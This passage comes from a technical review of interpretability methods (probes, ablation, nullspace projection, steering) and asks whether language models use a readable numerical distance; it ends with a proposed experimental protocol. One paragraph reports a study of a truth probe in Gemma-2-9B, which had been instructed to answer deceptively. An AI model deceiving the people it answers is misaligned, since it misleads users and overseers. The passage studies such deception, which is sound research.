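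The original probe may also fail completely on the new question. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) proposes that models project numbers into separate subspaces for separate tasks. Refitting the probe to the reversed scale would not help, since the new probe could learn to read either quantity. The researcher would need a question whose answer does not depend on distance, such as who wrote the numbers down. Asking which number is larger is riskier, because a model may be less confident about close numbers, and a probe could read that confidence instead of distance.

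### A readable comparison and a wrong answer

In other cases, a probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. Besides their log-ratio probes, Yuchi and colleagues trained a linear classifier at the last token to identify the larger number in questions that mixed scientific and ordinary notation. They compared the classifier's answers with those of seven open models, then fine-tuned the models on the same task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

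| Model | Model's answers | Order probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with a probe loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
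| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

Every probe was more than 90% accurate, while the models' answers before fine-tuning were 50% to 70% accurate. Some of the gap comes from the prompts. The probes read the question alone, but the models answered after seeing one worked example, and some copied its form. Llama-2-7B always chose the position that held the right answer in the example. Every model improved when given up to five examples, though the small models stayed near chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other.

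Like the log-ratio probe, the order probe can succeed even if the model never compares the numbers. Yuchi and colleagues argue that the models do compare them, because the order probe beat a method that predicted each size with its own probe and then compared the predictions, and beat it by a lot for four of the seven models. But a probe trained directly on the order might beat two probes trained on size even if the activation contained only the sizes.

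The fine-tuning in the last column added the classifier's error to the usual training objective, so it rewarded both a right answer and a readable order. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.8%. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, falling from 96.4% to 95.8%, but that is a difference of ten answers on 1,600 test questions and could easily be chance. The gains for Mistral-7B and the distilled Qwen model are too large to be chance.

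These gains show that making the order more readable can help a model learn the task, but because fine-tuning changed the models, they don't show that the original models used the direction the probe found. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they did not alter any activations while a model was answering.

### Removing what the probe reads

Ablation alters activations directly. To remove a direction u of length 1, a researcher replaces each activation h with

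h − (h·u)u

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. If the answers get worse, the model may have relied on that direction.

Dawes and colleagues applied ablation to a probe for distance. They gave models a drawing of a binary tree with three or seven nodes and shuffled node labels, and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, or through three nodes in order. They tested three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and three older chat models. The largest reasoning model gave the exact path in 88.5% of 1,000 problems.

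They recorded the activation at each node in the model's written path and reduced it to the ten directions with the most variation. Their distance probe, a metric probe for the number of steps between nodes, then mapped these directions to at most five dimensions. A separate ridge regression predicted each node's depth. Both probes beat a baseline that shuffled the true nodes, most clearly in layers 25 to 35 of the largest model. Unlike the distance probe, the depth probe transferred only weakly to deeper trees, with correlations of about .2 to .3.

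A simpler explanation for the distance result is that the probe reads only each node's place in the written answer. Along a shortest path, the number of steps between two nodes equals the number of places between them in the answer. Such a probe would therefore predict the distance perfectly in half the problems and partly in the rest. It would also transfer to deeper trees and do worse when the model wrote a wrong path, as the real probe did. The shuffled baseline can't rule out this explanation, because shuffling the nodes also destroys the link between place and distance.

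Dawes and colleagues combined the five distance dimensions with the depth direction and removed all six at layer 31, using only problems the model had originally solved. For comparison, they removed six random directions, the six directions with the most variation across the model's whole reasoning text, the six with the most variation across the node tokens, and the entire activation. Removing the probe's six dimensions lowered accuracy about as much as removing the main directions of the reasoning text, and nearly as much as removing those of the node tokens.

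This is good evidence that the subspace matters, but weaker evidence that it matters because it encodes distance. The probe could use only the ten directions in which node activations vary most, so its subspace was bound to overlap with the main directions of the node tokens. With 50 directions instead of ten, the probe predicted distance better, but removing its subspace changed the model's outputs less.

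The results were less clear outside the tree task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, another language model judged which reasoning steps depended on which, and the probe predicted distances in the graph of those dependencies.

| Model | Correlation of the distance probe | Accuracy lost, probe subspace removed | Accuracy lost, random subspace removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14B reasoning model | .29 | 5.5 points | 2.8 points |
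| 14B chat model | .26 | 33.8 points | 6.2 points |

The chat model's probe was slightly less accurate, but the chat model had by far the larger loss. Dawes and colleagues attribute the larger loss to a more fragile computation, not a stronger representation of distance.

All these losses were measured on problems that the model had first solved correctly, so any disturbance could only lower accuracy. A third task also included questions that the model first got wrong. The model originally answered 33 of 82 questions about common ancestors correctly. After the ablation, it kept 17 of those right answers and gained 16 new ones, for the same total. With a random subspace removed instead, it kept 24 and gained 11. The probe's subspace clearly influenced the answers, but removing it did not lower accuracy on this task.

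### Why a refitted probe can recover

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing a probe's direction usually leaves the information in place. The experiments used small four-layer networks on tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s in a string so far is even or odd. Jiang trained a probe, removed its direction, and trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. In one network, accuracy was .987 before the direction was removed and .988 with the new probe.

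For example, suppose the network writes a yes-or-no answer y twice, so that the activation is h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Setting that entry to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y exactly from the second entry. The network also fails if its later layers read the first entry, but its output stays the same if they read only the second.

A small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses the information. Jiang considers a large drop equally weak evidence about whether the model needs it. Jiang is right, but a large drop still shows that the later layers depend on that particular direction, provided that the same intervention on comparable random directions doesn't lower accuracy. Such a finding would be useful for the number probe.

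To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020. It trains a probe, removes the probe's direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. Removing many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

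Removing the whole subspace instead of one direction changed the conclusions. On the even-or-odd task and a similar task about permutations, removing one direction had reduced the accuracy above chance by 0 to 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while removing random subspaces reduced it by less than 4%. In two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, the losses on the even-or-odd task were 71% and 89%, against 2.4% and 1.3% for random subspaces. Removal was incomplete in these models, since only 4 of 16 runs at that scale reached chance within the limit of 256 directions.

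In one run, after Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe scored .514, barely above chance, but the network still solved the task well. Probes had been able to read the information in that layer, but the network did not need it there in linear form.

For a target that is a single number, such as a distance, there is a shortcut. An affine probe fitted by least squares can beat a constant guess only if some entry of the activation correlates with the target. Let c be the list of covariances between each entry and the distance. This is the probe's pattern, which generally differs from its weights w. Replacing every activation with

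h − (h·c)c / ‖c‖²

makes all the covariances zero, so no affine probe can do better than guess the average. In the two-entry example, c points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0). With real data, the covariances are estimates, so a refitted probe may still find a trace of the distance on new pairs.

Jiang also warns that ablation results depend on technical details. A probe fitted to standardised activations can, after conversion back to the original scale, point along a direction in which the real activations hardly vary. Removing that direction then has no effect, regardless of what the model uses. The probe and the intervention must also act on the same vector, which is easy to get wrong at the last layer because of the final normalisation.

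### Reading well and steering badly

A probe often works best at a different layer from the one where an intervention has the most effect. In Pythia-160M, Jiang's probe for bracket nesting depth reached 98.8% at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar mismatch in an image model trained to count objects. They copied activations from the model's run on a picture with two objects into its run on a picture with one. In the middle layers, copying the activation of a single object changed the answer to two, even though probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activation had no effect.

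A direction may also affect the answer for reasons other than those that make it readable. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They split the probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large learned list. Then they removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False".

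| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | .16 |
| 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's sensitivity | 12.1% | .05 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | .00 |

The features that contributed most to the probe's output were not the ones that most affected the model's answers. Removing the probe's whole direction still changed 18.1% of answers. When the researchers removed the 16 features that ranked high on both counts, the answers that changed went almost entirely from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing those features seems to have biased the model towards "False" instead of making it honest. In the number experiment, a change in the rating would be similarly ambiguous unless it went in the direction that the distance predicts.

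In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested reading and steering separately for facts such as "Paris is part of France". To test reading, they found a direction for each larger category and checked how often the directions identified the right category. To test steering, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now preferred Germany. For categories of organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scored .90 on reading and .65 on steering, while Qwen3 14B scored .80 and .12. Llama 3.1 8B averaged .56 on steering, compared with .001 for random directions of the same size.

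Reading also carried over to new domains much better than steering did. In Llama 3.1 8B, a map trained on one domain, such as places, often still identified categories in another, such as people, but interventions based on that map mostly failed. An integer probe that works under several wordings might therefore steer the rating under only one of them.

Results for numbers are encouraging. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes interventions on Qwen3-4B-Base as it compared lengths in different units. The method searches for a subspace where replacing the contents with those from another prompt changes the model's answer as predicted. Subspaces for the difference in log-number and the difference in unit worked better than subspaces for the two complete lengths. Hindupur and colleagues similarly found a single direction, just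 after the MLP of layer 15, that controls which of two numbers Qwen2.5-7B gives as the larger.

Both results suggest that models can use the outcome of a comparison, not just the separate numbers. However, these comparisons have a sign. The search also optimises for changing the answer, whereas a probe is fitted only to predict a distance. Neither result shows whether Llama-3.1-8B uses an unsigned distance to rate similarity.

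### A protocol for the number probe

Marjieh and colleagues ran no test of this kind, although it would require only open weights and a few thousand prompts.

The prompt first needs a small change. After the original colon, the next token is nearly always a space or "0", so its probability would barely change with the rating. Starting the model's reply with "Rating: 0." makes the informative digits come next, but it rules out a rating of exactly 1. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, also treats the probabilities of a first digit, of a complete answer and of the digits after a fixed beginning as separate measurements. For the number probe, the most useful outcome is the expected rating over complete answers.

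The researcher then fits a new probe at the final full stop. Its target should be the comparison part of Log-Linear distance, so that the intervention doesn't merely change how large each number seems. This gives the weights w and the pattern c, and two ways to raise the predicted distance by an amount δ:

h + δw / ‖w‖²  and  h + δc / (w·c)

Shifting the activation along w and shifting it along c both change the probe's output by exactly δ. The shift along w may not change what the model uses, however. The shift along c moves the activation the way it tends to move when the distance changes, so it also affects other linear readouts of the distance. In the two-entry example, the shift along w changes only the first entry, while the shift along c changes both.

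The numbers 200 and 300 are .33 apart. Lowering the predicted distance by .28 brings it to .05, the distance between 285 and 300. If the model uses the distance, its similarity rating for 200 and 300 should rise by about the difference between its ratings for real pairs .05 apart and real pairs .33 apart. A much smaller rise would suggest that the rating depends mostly on other signals.

If the model uses the distance the probe reads, a shift that raises the similarity rating should lower the rating when the prompt asks how different the numbers are. If the shift instead acted directly on the coming answer, it would push both ratings the same way. A yes-or-no question with a clear right answer, such as whether two numbers are within 10% of each other, gives a further test. The test-tube problems are less suitable because each contains three numbers.

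Removal tests whether the model needs the distance. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives a gentler version of ablation, which sets a direction to its average value μ instead of zero:

h − ((h − μ)·u)u

Here u is c scaled to length 1 and μ is the average activation. After the removal, a refitted probe should have no predictive power on unseen numbers. The ratings should then no longer correlate with the comparison part of the distance, but should still correlate with anything else the model uses. The test is worth repeating at several layers, chosen using separate validation pairs.

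The controls are as important as the intervention:

- Random directions at right angles to the probe's, with shifts of the same length. With 99 of them, the smallest possible p-value is .01.
- Random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along c.
- The direction for each number's typical distance, and the direction for string distance.
- The share of replies that are still valid ratings, and the accuracy on an unrelated request, such as repeating the first number.

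| Result | What it would support |
| --- | --- |
| Shifts along w and c both change the ratings by the predicted amount, in opposite directions on the two scales, and the controls do little | The model uses the distance, and the probe's direction is part of how it does so |
| Only shifts along c work | The model uses the distance, but reads it with different weights from the probe's |
| A shift moves both scales the same way | The direction carries the coming rating |
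| The direction for string distance changes the ratings just as much | The intervention does not isolate numerical distance |
| Random directions do as much | The intervention only disturbs the model |
| No shift or removal has an effect, and a refitted probe finds nothing | The model does not need a linearly readable distance at that layer and position |

Even with the last result, the model could still use a distance in several ways. Later layers could recompute it from the two numbers, or it could remain in a nonlinear form. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar null result for addition. In 73 problems, the experiment shifted activations along a probe direction for whether a digit receives a carried 1, and compared the effect with that of three random directions. Shifting along the probe direction was not enough to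 control the answer. The paper limits this conclusion to one direction at one token and one layer, and does not infer that the model ignores the carry.
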